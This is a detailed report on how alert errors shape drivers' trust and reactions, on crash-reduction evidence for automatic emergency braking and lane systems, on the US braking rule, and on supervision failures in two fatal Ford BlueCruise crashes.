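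Each participant completed six 18-minute drives with 15 events per drive. The system was right in 93%, 80% or 60% of the events in a drive (one, three or six errors). The errors were all misses in half of the drives and all false alarms in the other half. The first and last three events were always free of errors. After every event, the participants rated their trust from 0 to 100.

At 80% and 60% reliability, misses reduced trust more than false alarms did, and participants with the second task trusted the car less than those without it. After a miss, participants took 0.41 seconds longer to respond at the next takeover. After a false alarm, they responded 0.14 seconds faster, but that difference could easily be due to chance, so this experiment found no cry-wolf effect on response times. The car may be about to hit something when it requests a takeover, so ignoring the request is riskier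 than ignoring an early warning. That may be why false alarms had less influence here.

Misses can also make drivers more vigilant. *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) reports an experiment in which 48 people drove through a simulated suburb with automatic emergency braking (AEB). Depending on the condition, the AEB missed hazards, worked perfectly or gave false alarms. The experiment also varied how much of the driving the car did. The study calls the cars Level 3, but the drivers had to monitor the system for failures, as they would under partial automation.

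The braking system eventually failed in a situation that could have been fatal. Drivers whose system had been less sensitive, and so had missed more, were more vigilant and handled this failure better. More automation made drivers perform significantly worse, whichever way the braking system tended to err.

Misses slowed drivers in one experiment and helped them in the other, but the experiments measured different things. In the braking experiment, drivers had to notice a hazard after the system had failed, so closer attention to the road helped. Chen and Liu measured the next takeover after a miss and found that drivers remained sceptical of alerts after several errors. A sceptical driver may look for the obstacle before taking control, which delays the response when the alert is true. Misses can therefore weaken compliance with alerts as well as reliance on silence, just as false alarms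 made the students in Wiczorek and colleagues' study distrust a green light.

### Can a more reliable system make its rare failures worse?

Mahr and colleagues argue that drivers may come to trust warnings too much when missed hazards remain very rare over a long period. Lees and Lee found signs of this even in a short drive. Among drivers without a distracting task, those with the accurate system took their foot off the accelerator later than those with no alarms, possibly because they were waiting for the alarm.

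Chen and Liu similarly found that, on average, drivers responded 0.65 seconds later to an obstacle the system missed than to one with a takeover request. For drivers with the tablet task and the 93% reliable system, the gap was 1.57 seconds (6.09 against 4.52). At 70 km/h, a car covers about 30 metres in that time. Some delay is inevitable without an alert, but it was largest with the system that had given drivers the least reason to expect a miss. This evidence is limited because each driver encountered only one miss at that level of reliability.

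A failure can become more dangerous when it is rare and still cause less harm in total. If m is the share of hazards that the system misses, then:

share of hazards the driver fails to avoid = m × (failure rate without an alert) + (1 − m) × (failure rate with an alert)

In Mahr and colleagues' experiment, drivers failed in 70.3% of manoeuvres when an expected alert did not come and in 1.4% when it did. At those rates, drivers would fail to avoid 2.1% of hazards if the system missed 1% of them, and 8.3% if it missed 10%, assuming they were no more watchful with the less reliable system.

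More frequent misses should make drivers more watchful, but probably not enough to offset the extra misses. For the system that missed 10% of hazards to do as well as the one that missed 1%, its drivers could fail at only about 8% of the hazards it missed. In the same experiment, drivers who had no alerts and knew they had to watch for themselves failed at 19.1%. Drivers with an unreliable system seem unlikely to do so much better than that. Making a system miss more hazards would therefore be a poor way to keep drivers attentive, unless the extra misses were harmless.

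The few hazards that a better system still misses may be the ones people also find hardest to spot, such as those in fog. If drivers respond to better alerts by looking at their phones more often, they may do worse even when the alert works.

### How a person decides to trust

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic risk uncertainty assessment for driver over-trust and under-trust*, measured how people's decisions to trust a car change with its reliability. Thirty people watched videos of a simulated car approaching a difficult manoeuvre, such as passing a broken-down vehicle or turning left in fog. They had six seconds to press a button for "trust" or "distrust", and then saw whether the car succeeded. Each person made 240 decisions in blocks where the car succeeded 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. They knew that reliability would vary between blocks, but not what it was.

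The researchers describe each decision with a drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick choices between two options. It works as follows:

1. The person starts at a point z between two boundaries. The lower boundary, at 0, means distrust and the upper one, at a, means trust.
2. Evidence moves the person up or down over time. The average speed of this movement is the drift rate, v, and random noise makes the path irregular.
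3. The person decides on reaching either boundary. A stronger drift usually means a faster and more predictable decision.
4. A short extra time covers seeing the scene and pressing the button.

If the person has enough time to decide, the model gives:

chance of trusting = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

At the middle of the five difficulty levels, the drift rate was 1.379 for the 90% reliable car, 0.595 for the 70% reliable car and 0.028 for the 50% reliable car. With almost no drift, the decision to trust the 50% reliable car was close to a coin toss. The table shows the resulting chance of trusting each car and how often trust or distrust would be a mistake.

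| Car succeeds | Person trusts | Person trusts and car fails | Person distrusts and car succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 9.8% | 1.4% |
| 70% | 79% | 23.7% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 51% | 25.5% | 24.5% |

When the 90% reliable car fails, the person has almost certainly trusted it, compared with only about half the time when the 50% reliable car fails. Misplaced trust is still far rarer overall with the 90% reliable car because it fails much less often. These calculations assume that people cannot tell which manoeuvres will fail, so they don't show how much better a perceptive driver could do.

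Participants gained ten points for trusting a car that succeeded and lost ten for trusting one that failed. Distrusting a car earned five points if it failed and nothing if it succeeded, so trusting earned more on average when the car succeeded more than 60% of the time. For someone who knew only each car's overall reliability, the best strategy was to trust the 90% and 70% cars every time and the 50% car never. By that standard, participants trusted the 70% car too little and the 50% car too much.

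High reliability also made people less sensitive to the difficulty of the scenario. With the 50% reliable car, the modelled probability that participants trusted it fell from 67% in the easiest scenario to 39% in the hardest. With the 90% reliable car, it stayed above 99% in both, although participants knew that failures were more likely in harder scenarios. This suggests that people stop adjusting to fog and traffic once a system has proved reliable. That may not have been a mistake, since trusting the car was still the better choice if it succeeded in more than 60% of the hard cases.

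The model closely reproduces the participants' decision times, but Ding and colleagues tested it on the same decisions they had used to set its parameters, so its accuracy with new people or situations is unknown. It describes groups and cannot predict what one driver will do. The participants judged videos and did not steer, whereas real drivers have to keep watching and can change their minds.

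### How trust changes during a drive

A driver's trust also depends on what happened a few minutes earlier. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, follow three things second by second: trust in the automation, perceived risk and mental workload. Each is on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule for trust is:

trust one second later = a × trust now + b × complexity + c

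Complexity is 1 when the car is in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. Here a sets how much of the driver's current trust carries over, b is the effect of the construction zone, and c is a constant that raises or lowers trust. (These letters mean different things in the drift-diffusion model.) Perceived risk and workload follow the same rule, with their own values of a, b and c.

The model then predicts whether the driver will use the automation by comparing trust, perceived risk and workload with that driver's own threshold for each. The driver lets the car drive if trust or workload is above its threshold, or if perceived risk is below its threshold, and otherwise takes control. The model has 12 numbers per driver in total.

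Suppose a particular driver decides whether to take control based only on trust, with a = 0.98, b = −0.01, c = 0.014 and a threshold of 0.6. On an ordinary road, trust settles at 0.7 and the driver lets the car drive. In a construction zone, trust falls below 0.6 after 12 seconds, so the driver takes control. If the zone lasts 30 seconds, trust is down to about 0.47 by the end. It then takes another 41 seconds to climb back above 0.6, and the driver keeps steering until it does, even though the construction zone has ended.

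Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to 16 people, who drove through a simulated city with conditional automation and rated their trust, perceived risk and workload at junctions. For nine of them, the model matched all three sets of ratings with a typical error of no more than 0.1. For 13, it was right more than 80% of the time about whether they were using the automation. It was right 100% of the time for two of those 13, but they never switched during the period the model covered, which makes their behaviour easy to predict. Trust and perceived risk explained most of the switching, and workload mattered for only one person.

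Prediction was harder. For the seven people whom the model fitted best, the researchers fitted it again using only the first half of each drive, then used it to predict the second half. The model was right more than 80% of the time for four of them, but only 36%, 41% and 67% of the time for the other three. For one driver, it predicted all three later takeovers from about five minutes of data. Some of the poor predictions occurred because one person's workload ratings never changed in the first half, so the model had nothing to learn from.

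The automation in this experiment never made a mistake, so the model has not yet been tested on false alarms and misses, the errors that matter most here. Both could be added as inputs, but trust might have to recover at a different speed. With a = 0.98, half of any lost trust returns in about 34 seconds. Drivers in Abe and colleagues' study had still not regained their trust after six correct trials of about three minutes each. Setting a to 0.999, which halves the loss in about 11.5 minutes, would be closer to that result.

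### How many drivers switch systems off

A driver who has had enough of an alert can often turn it off, which removes the true alerts along with the false ones. Mueller reports observations of more than 2,000 cars that arrived at dealerships of six carmakers in 2023. The share with each system switched on varied widely:

| System in the car | Switched on |
|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking (AEB) | 93% |
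| Lane departure warning only | 57% |
| Lane departure warning and prevention | 87% (76% both, 11% warning only) |

Of the cars that could only warn of a lane departure, 43% had the warning off, while 7% of cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) had that off. Annoyance is a plausible reason, since a lane departure warning can sound even when a driver crosses a marking on purpose, while AEB does nothing on most drives. A similar study in 2016 found that drivers were more likely to leave lane systems on if the alerts were vibrations rather than beeps. It also found that almost all cars with blind spot detection had it on.

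These figures record how each car was set when it reached the dealership, but not why. Some systems turn back on automatically, as AEB does each time a Ford Mustang Mach-E starts, so a high figure may partly reflect the default setting. Drivers can also ignore a system that is on, so lane departure warnings were still influencing the driver in at most 57% of those cars.

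## Do alerts and automatic braking prevent crashes when a person drives?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents about half of the crashes in which a driver runs into the car ahead. A collision warning without braking prevents roughly a sixth to a quarter of them. The effect of lane departure warnings on crashes was too small to distinguish from zero in a study of 98 million cars. These figures come from police crash reports, so they reflect ignored alerts, late reactions and systems that drivers switched off.

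### How researchers compare cars with and without a system

Counting crashes per car would be misleading, because cars with AEB tend to be newer and their owners may drive more or less than other people. Most studies deal with this through a method called quasi-induced exposure. For each group of cars, researchers count the crashes that the system should prevent and a second kind that it should not affect. For AEB, the first kind is running into the car ahead and the second is being hit from behind. A car that spends more time in traffic should have more of both, so using the ratio between them largely cancels out differences in how much people drive:

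reduction in crashes = 1 − (A / B) / (C / D)

Here A is the number of times cars with AEB hit the car ahead, and B is the number of times another car hit them from behind. C and D are the same counts for cars without AEB.

The largest studies come from PARTS, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers pool their records with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025), A/B is 6,104/25,925, or 0.235, and C/D is 5,213/10,502, or 0.496. The first ratio is 53% lower than the second. PARTS put the reduction at 48% after adjusting for the car's model year, the calendar year, the state and whether the car belonged to a fleet.

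That study was mainly meant to check the method against actual mileage. Nine carmakers supplied odometer readings for 8.6 million vehicles. Cars with AEB hit the car ahead 9.1 times per 100 million miles, compared with 22.0 for cars without it. With the same adjustments as before, the reduction was 50% (95% confidence interval 47% to 53%). The two methods agree closely, so differences in mileage do not explain the benefit. However, the check covered only one small SUV and one pickup from each carmaker, and PARTS could not link the miles to the driver's age or to wet roads.

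Cars with AEB were hit from behind 6% less often per mile than cars without it. A more cautious calculation gave a range from 14% less to 3% more, so the decrease may be due to chance. Neither calculation points to the substantial increase we would expect if AEB often caused rear-end crashes by braking for no reason, which is a common worry.

### What crash records cannot separate

People who choose a car with AEB may already be more careful drivers. Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2024), in *AI at the Wheel*, tried to account for this using police reports of accidents in Texas from 2010 to 2018. Carmakers often add driver assistance to the expensive versions of a model first. The top version of the Acura MDX got it in 2015 and the middle version in 2018, while the basic version did not get it during the study period. From 2015, someone who bought the top version for its comforts also got the safety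 systems, whether or not they cared about them. Comparing model years of the same version before and after the change should therefore reduce the influence of careful buyers.

In their Texas study of AEB, adaptive cruise control, lane departure warning and blind spot systems, Maheshri and colleagues found that accidents of all kinds fell by nearly 60% and fatal accidents by nearly two-thirds. These reductions are hard to believe, because AEB has the largest effect of the systems measured in other studies and prevents only about half of one type of crash. Other improvements in newer cars may account for part of the fall. PARTS notes that new cars with many assistance systems have fewer crashes overall, and it lowers its estimates for model years from 2020 onwards to avoid crediting AEB with this difference. The Texas study makes it less likely that careful buyers explain the whole benefit,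 but it is a poor guide to how large the benefit is.

The PARTS data record which systems a car had when it left the factory, but not whether they were on when it crashed. The dealership figures that Mueller reports allow a rough estimate of the difference this makes. If AEB is on in 93% of cars and cuts crashes by 49% across all of them, it cuts crashes by about 53% where it is on. If lane departure warning is on in 57% of cars and cuts crashes by 2% across all of them, it cuts crashes by about 3.5% where it is on. These estimates assume that drivers who switch a system off are otherwise no more likely to crash. Switching off can explain only a small part of the gap between the two systems.

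Police reports also miss minor crashes, so if AEB turns a serious collision into a bump that nobody reports, the crash appears to have been prevented. Underreporting is a particular problem for pedestrian crashes. More than 90% of those in the PARTS data involved an injury, probably in part because people seldom report the harmless ones. PARTS therefore leaves out pedestrian crashes without a known injury.

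### Warnings with and without braking

In the best-known comparison of warning and braking, published in 2017, Cicchino at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that forward collision warning alone reduced rear-end crashes by 27%, while warning and automatic braking together cut them by about half. Adding braking would therefore prevent about 23 more of every 100 such crashes, probably because the drivers in those crashes would have missed the warning, reacted too late or braked too gently. A 2022 PARTS study of cars from model years 2015 to 2020 found reductions of about 16% for the warning alone and 49% for the two together.

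Both estimates for the warning alone are much smaller than the effects in simulators. In the experiment by Naujoks and colleagues, even the worst alert system prevented about three-quarters of near misses, but the drivers met a conflict every few minutes and could expect another. On a real road, the alert may be the first true one in months, and it may come when the driver is looking at a phone.

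Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has improved since 2017. *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025), by MITRE, the non-profit that runs the analysis for the PARTS partnership, summarises a PARTS study of 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. AEB reduced rear-end crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017, and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. The average was 49%, according to NHTSA's *PARTS*. Carmakers have a say in every PARTS decision, which might raise doubts about this favourable result, but IIHS, which is funded by insurers, had already found a reduction of about half.

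A follow-up study, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), grouped the crashes by the worst injury anyone suffered. It also adjusted for more factors, including the driver's age and sex, alcohol, distraction, weather and speed limit. The table shows the estimated reduction in the type of crash each system is meant to prevent. "Unclear" means the effect could be zero.

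| System | Type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | Hitting the car ahead | 49.1% | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| Pedestrian AEB | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% (injury crashes only) | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Lane departure warning | Leaving the road | Unclear (2%) | Unclear (5%) | Unclear |
| Warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road | 5.3% | 9.2% | Unclear |
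| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Leaving the road | 4.4% | 10.6% | 12% |

AEB reduces injury crashes more than crashes in general because it can slow a car enough to prevent injuries even when it doesn't prevent the collision. IIHS demonstrated the value of lower speed in 2013 by driving a Mercedes into the back of a parked Chevrolet at 25 mph and again at 12 mph, the speed that would remain after automatic braking. Repairs cost about $28,000 after the faster crash and $5,700 after the slower one. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the car had only 23% as much energy at 12 mph as at 25 mph.

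The benefit is smaller for the most serious crashes, possibly because these more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers. The estimate is also less certain, with a range of 36% to 47%. PARTS could not produce a stable estimate for deaths alone.

### Where automatic braking helps less

AEB was less effective in bad weather, on poor road surfaces, for older drivers and in full-size pickups. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examined 495,253 crashes in which a driver hit the car ahead, and found that cars with AEB made up an unexpectedly large share of crashes on curves, on wintry roads and involving older drivers. This does not directly measure how well AEB works, and PARTS treats the results as leads for further research. They are plausible, though, because a car on ice needs more distance to stop however promptly it brakes, and on a bend the sensors may detect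 the car ahead later. Drivers also struggle on ice and bends, so AEB may be least effective where they most need it.

The benefit for pedestrians is much less certain than for people in cars. IIHS found in 2022 that AEB with pedestrian detection cut pedestrian crashes by 27%, three times the PARTS figure of about 9%, though PARTS also counted crashes with cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs. Both figures are averages across good and bad conditions. Mueller reports that these systems work by day and on lit roads but can perform poorly in the dark, although newer cars are improving. PARTS also found that cars with pedestrian AEB were overrepresented in crashes with people aged 15 to 19, but did not establish why.

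### When the driver cannot respond

A warning helps only if the driver can act on it. Mueller points out that many drivers in lane departure crashes are asleep or otherwise incapacitated, so they may not respond to a beep or a vibration. A car that brakes or steers by itself does not need the driver to respond at once. Drivers' inability to respond is the best explanation for why lane departure warning prevents so few crashes, although some earlier studies found that it reduced police-reported crashes.

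Adding lane keeping, which steers the car back towards its lane, works somewhat better than the warning alone. But the difference is small, and the ranges for the effect on all crashes overlap, at −0.5% to 4.7% for the warning alone and 3.1% to 7.4% for the warning with lane keeping. The lane results therefore only weakly support the idea that systems that act prevent more crashes than systems that only warn, while the rear-end results support it much more strongly.

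Lane keeping may help less than AEB because a sleeping driver whom it steers back into the lane will soon drift out again, whereas the danger ahead is usually over once AEB has stopped the car. Lane keeping also needs visible markings, which snow or wear can hide, and drivers often switch it off. Adding lane centring, which steers continuously, made no clear difference to the total number of crashes. IIHS likewise found no extra crash reduction from partial automation, which includes lane centring.

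The lane figures are also less reliable than those for AEB. Cars tend to leave the road on fast rural roads, whereas cars hit from behind are more often in traffic, so rear-end crashes are a poor measure of how much rural driving a person does. The PARTS mileage study put the reduction from active lane systems at 13%, but the range, from a 40% reduction to a 25% increase, is too wide to show whether the systems help.

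Blind spot warnings can prevent crashes even when the car takes no action itself. Cicchino found in 2018 that blind spot detection reduced lane-change crashes by 14%. A driver about to change lanes is awake and already making a decision, and the safe response is to wait, which is much easier than making an emergency stop.

### Do alerts make people worse drivers?

If drivers come to depend on alerts and stop improving, crash statistics could hide the gradual harm. *General Behavioral Impact of Smart System Warnings* (Yang, Agarwal and Konana, 2025), a study of driving habits, does not support the headline of a Brighter Side of News article about it, *Advanced driving assistance systems can do more harm than good, study finds*. The article presents the study as evidence of a similar harm.

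Yang and colleagues analysed sensor data from 195,743 cars that one large carmaker sold in the US in 2018 and 2019. Some had only blind spot detection, some had lane departure and forward collision warnings, and some had none of these. According to New Atlas' *Your car’s 'safety' bleeps may actually degrade safe driving*, the study defined speeding as driving more than one standard deviation above the average speed on the same stretch of road, whatever the legal limit, and hard braking as slowing by more than 6 mph in a second. The table compares cars that had alerts with cars that had none. The monthly figures come from Texas McCombs' *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire*, an account from Agarwal's university.

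| Measure | Blind spot detection | Lane departure and forward collision warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking per day | 6.76% less | 5.65% more |
| Speeding per day | 9.34% less | 5.34% more |
| Speeding, for each further month of use | 0.40% less | 0.32% more |
| Collisions | 19% fewer | 15% fewer |

Cars with the urgent warnings had 15% fewer collisions, even though their drivers sped and braked hard more often. The researchers estimated that the extra hard braking reduced the safety benefit by 1.71% and the extra speeding by 1.66%. Even if these are percentage points and can be added, they total about 3.4 points, much less than the reduction in collisions.

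Yang and colleagues attribute the contrast to two kinds of thinking. An urgent alert triggers a fast, automatic reaction from which the driver learns little, and the driver may then take more risks because the car seems to be monitoring the road. A blind spot light leaves time to reflect, so the driver gradually learns to check more carefully. The researchers predicted that women would be slower than men to take extra risks with the urgent warnings and quicker to learn from the blind spot light, and the data matched. Agarwal suggests repeating an alert after the danger has passed, when the driver has time to think about what happened.

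The data fit this account but do not prove it. Forward collision warnings are meant to make people brake, so some of the extra hard braking may be drivers responding to the alert as intended. The speeding result is harder to explain this way. People who buy cars with different alerts may also drive differently, although the researchers controlled for the car's features and the drivers' demographics. The month-by-month changes are better evidence of an effect on habits, because a fixed difference between buyers would not produce a growing gap.

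None of this evidence measures skill. To find out whether alerts stop people learning, researchers would have to compare drivers who had used alerts for months or years with drivers who hadn't, and test how well both groups detect hazards without them. Drivers in Mahr and colleagues' study did badly when alerts they expected didn't come, but that was within a single session and could reflect misplaced trust rather than lost ability. The evidence so far suggests that alerts change drivers' habits slightly, for the better with one type of alert and for the worse with another.

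The crash studies put a limit on how much these habits can matter. The PARTS figures already include any rear-end crashes caused by drivers with AEB following more closely or paying less attention, and they still show about 50% fewer rear-end crashes with AEB. Extra speeding could cause other kinds of crash that those figures leave out, but cars with active lane systems did not run off the road more often.

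### The US braking rule

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (May 2024) requires forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians, on almost all new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The systems must brake for a vehicle ahead at up to 90 mph and for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph, and they must work in the dark. Large carmakers have until 1 September 2029 to comply.

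That deadline may move to 1 September 2031, with a further year for small manufacturers, under a proposal NHTSA announced on 24 November 2026 in a press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite that title, the extension is not final. The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the change, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the law firm Nelson Mullins. A court challenge to the rule is on hold in the meantime.

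NHTSA says it extended the deadline because the technology has improved less than it expected. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars could not consistently avoid a collision at high speed or in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group argues that carmakers had more than five years to prepare, that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB, and that by NHTSA's own estimate the rule would save hundreds of lives a year. Maheshri and colleagues oppose a mandate because they believe buyers already know what these systems are worth and can choose to pay for them. That argument is weaker for rear-end crashes, because the people in the car ahead benefit from the braking but had no say in whether the driver behind bought it.

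Since most new cars already have AEB, a delay would mainly postpone better performance at high speed and in the dark, the conditions in which the Ford in San Antonio hit the stopped Honda. But a system that reacts to weaker evidence at 90 mph may also brake needlessly more often, and NHTSA has asked for data on this before it decides. In the PARTS mileage data, cars with AEB were not hit from behind more often, which is somewhat reassuring, but the data cover model years 2018 to 2023, before carmakers had to meet the new standard.

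## What happens to attention when the car drives and a person supervises?

When a car steers and controls its own speed, the person supervising it tends to watch the road less and react to hazards later, often while feeling more aware than usual. Crash studies have found no convincing evidence that this kind of partial automation prevents more crashes than automatic emergency braking (AEB) and lane keeping alone. In two fatal crashes in 2024, supervising drivers hit stopped cars at over 70 mph without braking, and the software that monitored their eyes classed both as attentive.

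### How supervision fails

Supervising a car looks easier than driving it, but people are bad at watching for a rare event when they have little else to do. Supervision usually fails in steps:

1. The car steers and keeps its distance from traffic, so the driver only has to watch.
2. Many miles pass without a mistake, and the driver's trust grows.
3. The driver looks away from the road more often, or for longer.
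4. The driver's picture of the traffic gets weaker, including how fast the gap ahead is closing and whether there is room to swerve.
5. When a hazard appears that the car does not handle, the driver recognises it later and has less time to act.

A driver who only supervises stops taking part in the loop of looking, deciding and acting, which psychologists call the out-of-the-loop problem. If a driver who is steering looks away for too long, the car drifts, which reminds them to look back. With partial automation the car stays in its lane, so looking away seems to do no harm and easily becomes a habit.

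People also miss more hazards when they do not expect any. The NTSB cites two laboratory experiments in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. When half of the clips contained a hazard, younger people needed about a quarter of a second to reach 80% accuracy, and older people needed nearly half a second. When only 1% of clips contained a hazard, people missed it 57% of the time, even though the hazards were obvious. Partial automation probably has a similar effect on the road, because the car handles most bends and slowing traffic itself, so the driver rarely has to step in.

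### Feeling more aware, reacting later

A simulator study by psychologist George Nasser and colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia found that drivers misjudge their own awareness. According to the university's account, *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025), participants travelled about six kilometres with or without automation. They rated their awareness of the situation, and the researchers measured how they responded to hazards.

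Drivers with automation rated their own awareness higher than people driving for themselves did, but they travelled further before reacting, both to hazards they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and to surprises, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a sign. Downes reports that their hazard recognition was significantly poorer, but does not give the size of the difference or the number of participants.

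Nasser's explanation is that drivers monitor the car less as they come to trust it. Some drivers may instead have noticed the hazard in time but waited to see whether the car would deal with it. Either way, the driver acts too late if the car does nothing. Knowing what the car cannot do would help a driver who is waiting, but one who is looking elsewhere needs a reason to look back.

In interviews reported in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Tesla owners also said they could monitor their surroundings better with Autopilot on than when driving manually, and saw this as a key advantage. They may be partly right, because some earlier studies found that awareness increases with automation. Drivers who no longer have to steer can use the spare attention to check the mirrors or to read messages. The danger is that a driver who reads messages may feel as well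 informed as one who checks the mirrors.

### Where supervising drivers look

For *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people in a simulator built around a real Peugeot 308. The car alternated between manual driving and conditional automation. Unlike people in most earlier studies, the participants had no other task while the car drove and had to stay focused on the driving. A tablet beside them showed the speed limit, upcoming events such as roadworks, and how well the car was perceiving its surroundings.

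Participants kept their attention on the road when they drove manually, but spent long periods looking at the tablet when the car was driving. The tablet showed information about the drive, so they were not distracted in the usual sense, but it would not have shown them a child about to step off the kerb. The result suggests that drivers look at the road less under automation even when they have no phone or film to watch. But the tablet was new to participants and gave them several reasons to look at it, so they may have looked at it more than they would at a familiar dashboard.

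When people have another task, they can look at the road much less while the car drives. Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues, in which drivers directed 75.4% of their gaze at the road when driving manually and 41.2% when the car was driving. Attention can also fall quickly, as *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* reports from an experiment that recorded brain activity through 30 scalp electrodes while people drove on a simulated rural road.

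Several on-road studies cited by the NTSB found that drivers handle phones and other devices more under partial automation than in manual driving, and look away from the road for longer at a time. Automation may not cause all of this difference, since drivers can choose when to switch it on and may do so because the road is quiet or because they want to use their phone. It is also unclear how supervising affects drivers' ability to anticipate hazards. A UMass project on this question is due to run until the end of 2026.

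### San Antonio: one second of looking at the road

In the San Antonio crash, a Ford Mach-E on BlueCruise hit a stopped Honda. The car recorded where the driver was looking. Its attention reminder, which is triggered when the driver looks away for five seconds without a break, showed a message and sounded a chime 29 seconds before impact and again at 8 seconds. The table shows where he looked during the last five seconds.

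| Where the driver looked | For how long | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds | 47 metres |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 13 metres |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds | 53 metres |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 13 metres |
| Central screen | 1.0 second | 33 metres |
| Road | 0.2 seconds | 7 metres |

The driver was following directions to a charging station, which the screen would have displayed. None of his looks at the screen lasted longer than two seconds, the maximum NHTSA recommends when carmakers design displays. Each glance at the road restarted the reminder's count, so the software classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no further alert. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, expects the best systems to detect when a driver looks away for a total of 10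 seconds in any 30.

The Ford's driver never looked at the road for more than 0.4 seconds at a time, which was probably too short to see that the Honda was stationary. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens (2007) that the NTSB cites, drivers who had just looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard, and collisions were more frequent. After looks inside the car of less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and had no collisions.

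An attentive driver would have had a good chance of avoiding the crash. The road was straight and lit, and the view ahead was clear for about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on, and the driver of the Chevrolet ahead had changed lanes in time. Inexperience does not explain the crash, because the Ford's driver had owned the car since new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and, the NTSB concluded, understood how BlueCruise worked.

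According to Ford's notes of a later conversation, the driver said "he was definitely paying attention to the road". That would fit the false sense of awareness in the Macquarie study, but someone who has just been in a fatal crash may have other reasons to say so.

The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.326 grams per decilitre, about four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver to be drunk. The NTSB could not establish whether that was why he had stopped. Police found no sign that the other driver had been drinking.

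### Philadelphia: a phone at the top of the steering wheel

The Philadelphia crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, in a work zone on Interstate 95. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Mach-E using the hands-free system BlueCruise hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph zone and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of both stopped cars died.

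The attention reminder came on 26 seconds before the impact, and three seconds later the monitoring system recorded that the Ford's driver was looking at the road again. It recorded her eyes as on the road throughout the last five seconds and rated her attentive, with high confidence. But a still image from two seconds before the crash shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel.

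The investigators put a test driver in the same position as the driver in the crash, in another Mach-E, and had him look at a phone held between the top of the steering wheel and the windscreen. The software consistently recorded him as looking at the road. The camera is on the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot capture a phone held there. The driver in the crash could therefore have looked at her phone indefinitely without setting off an alert.

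She had also been drinking. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. A blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, which may have worsened her impairment.

Her speed left less time to react. Because the road curved, she could have seen the Elantra for only about 5 seconds at 71 mph, compared with 7.9 seconds at 45 mph, even with no other traffic in the way. The Hyundai that swerved at the last moment probably blocked part of that view. Ford's optional speed assistance lets drivers set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit it detects, and BlueCruise works without it. The car's map gave the normal limit of 55 mph for this stretch, so even with speed assistance on, the car could have travelled at 75 mph unless its camera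 had read the work zone signs.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by her phone. It attributed the distraction to her misusing BlueCruise and relying on it too much. It listed her speed and Ford's failure to integrate speed assistance properly with BlueCruise as contributing causes.

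This crash shows less about how supervising affects attention than the San Antonio crash does, because a drunk driver looking at a phone at 72 mph could easily have crashed in any car. BlueCruise may still have made it easier for her to use the phone by keeping the car in its lane and holding its speed.

### Why neither Ford braked

Both cars had AEB switched on, but it did not brake in either crash. In Philadelphia, the car's log shows that the sensors first registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 15 metres away. The software rated its confidence in this detection at 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and AEB requires a 5. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to react, and the NTSB could not establish whether the warning sounded. In San Antonio, AEB never requested braking, and the module that should have stored the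 sensor data recorded nothing about the crash.

Braking could have saved lives even if it had started too late to avoid a collision. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph that starts braking hard 146 feet (about 45 metres) from a stopped car will hit it at about 39 mph. In a study of US crashes that the NTSB cites, the chance of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. The new US standard requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) to avoid hitting a stopped car only at speeds up to 62 mph. It does not specify how much AEB must slow the car at higher speeds.

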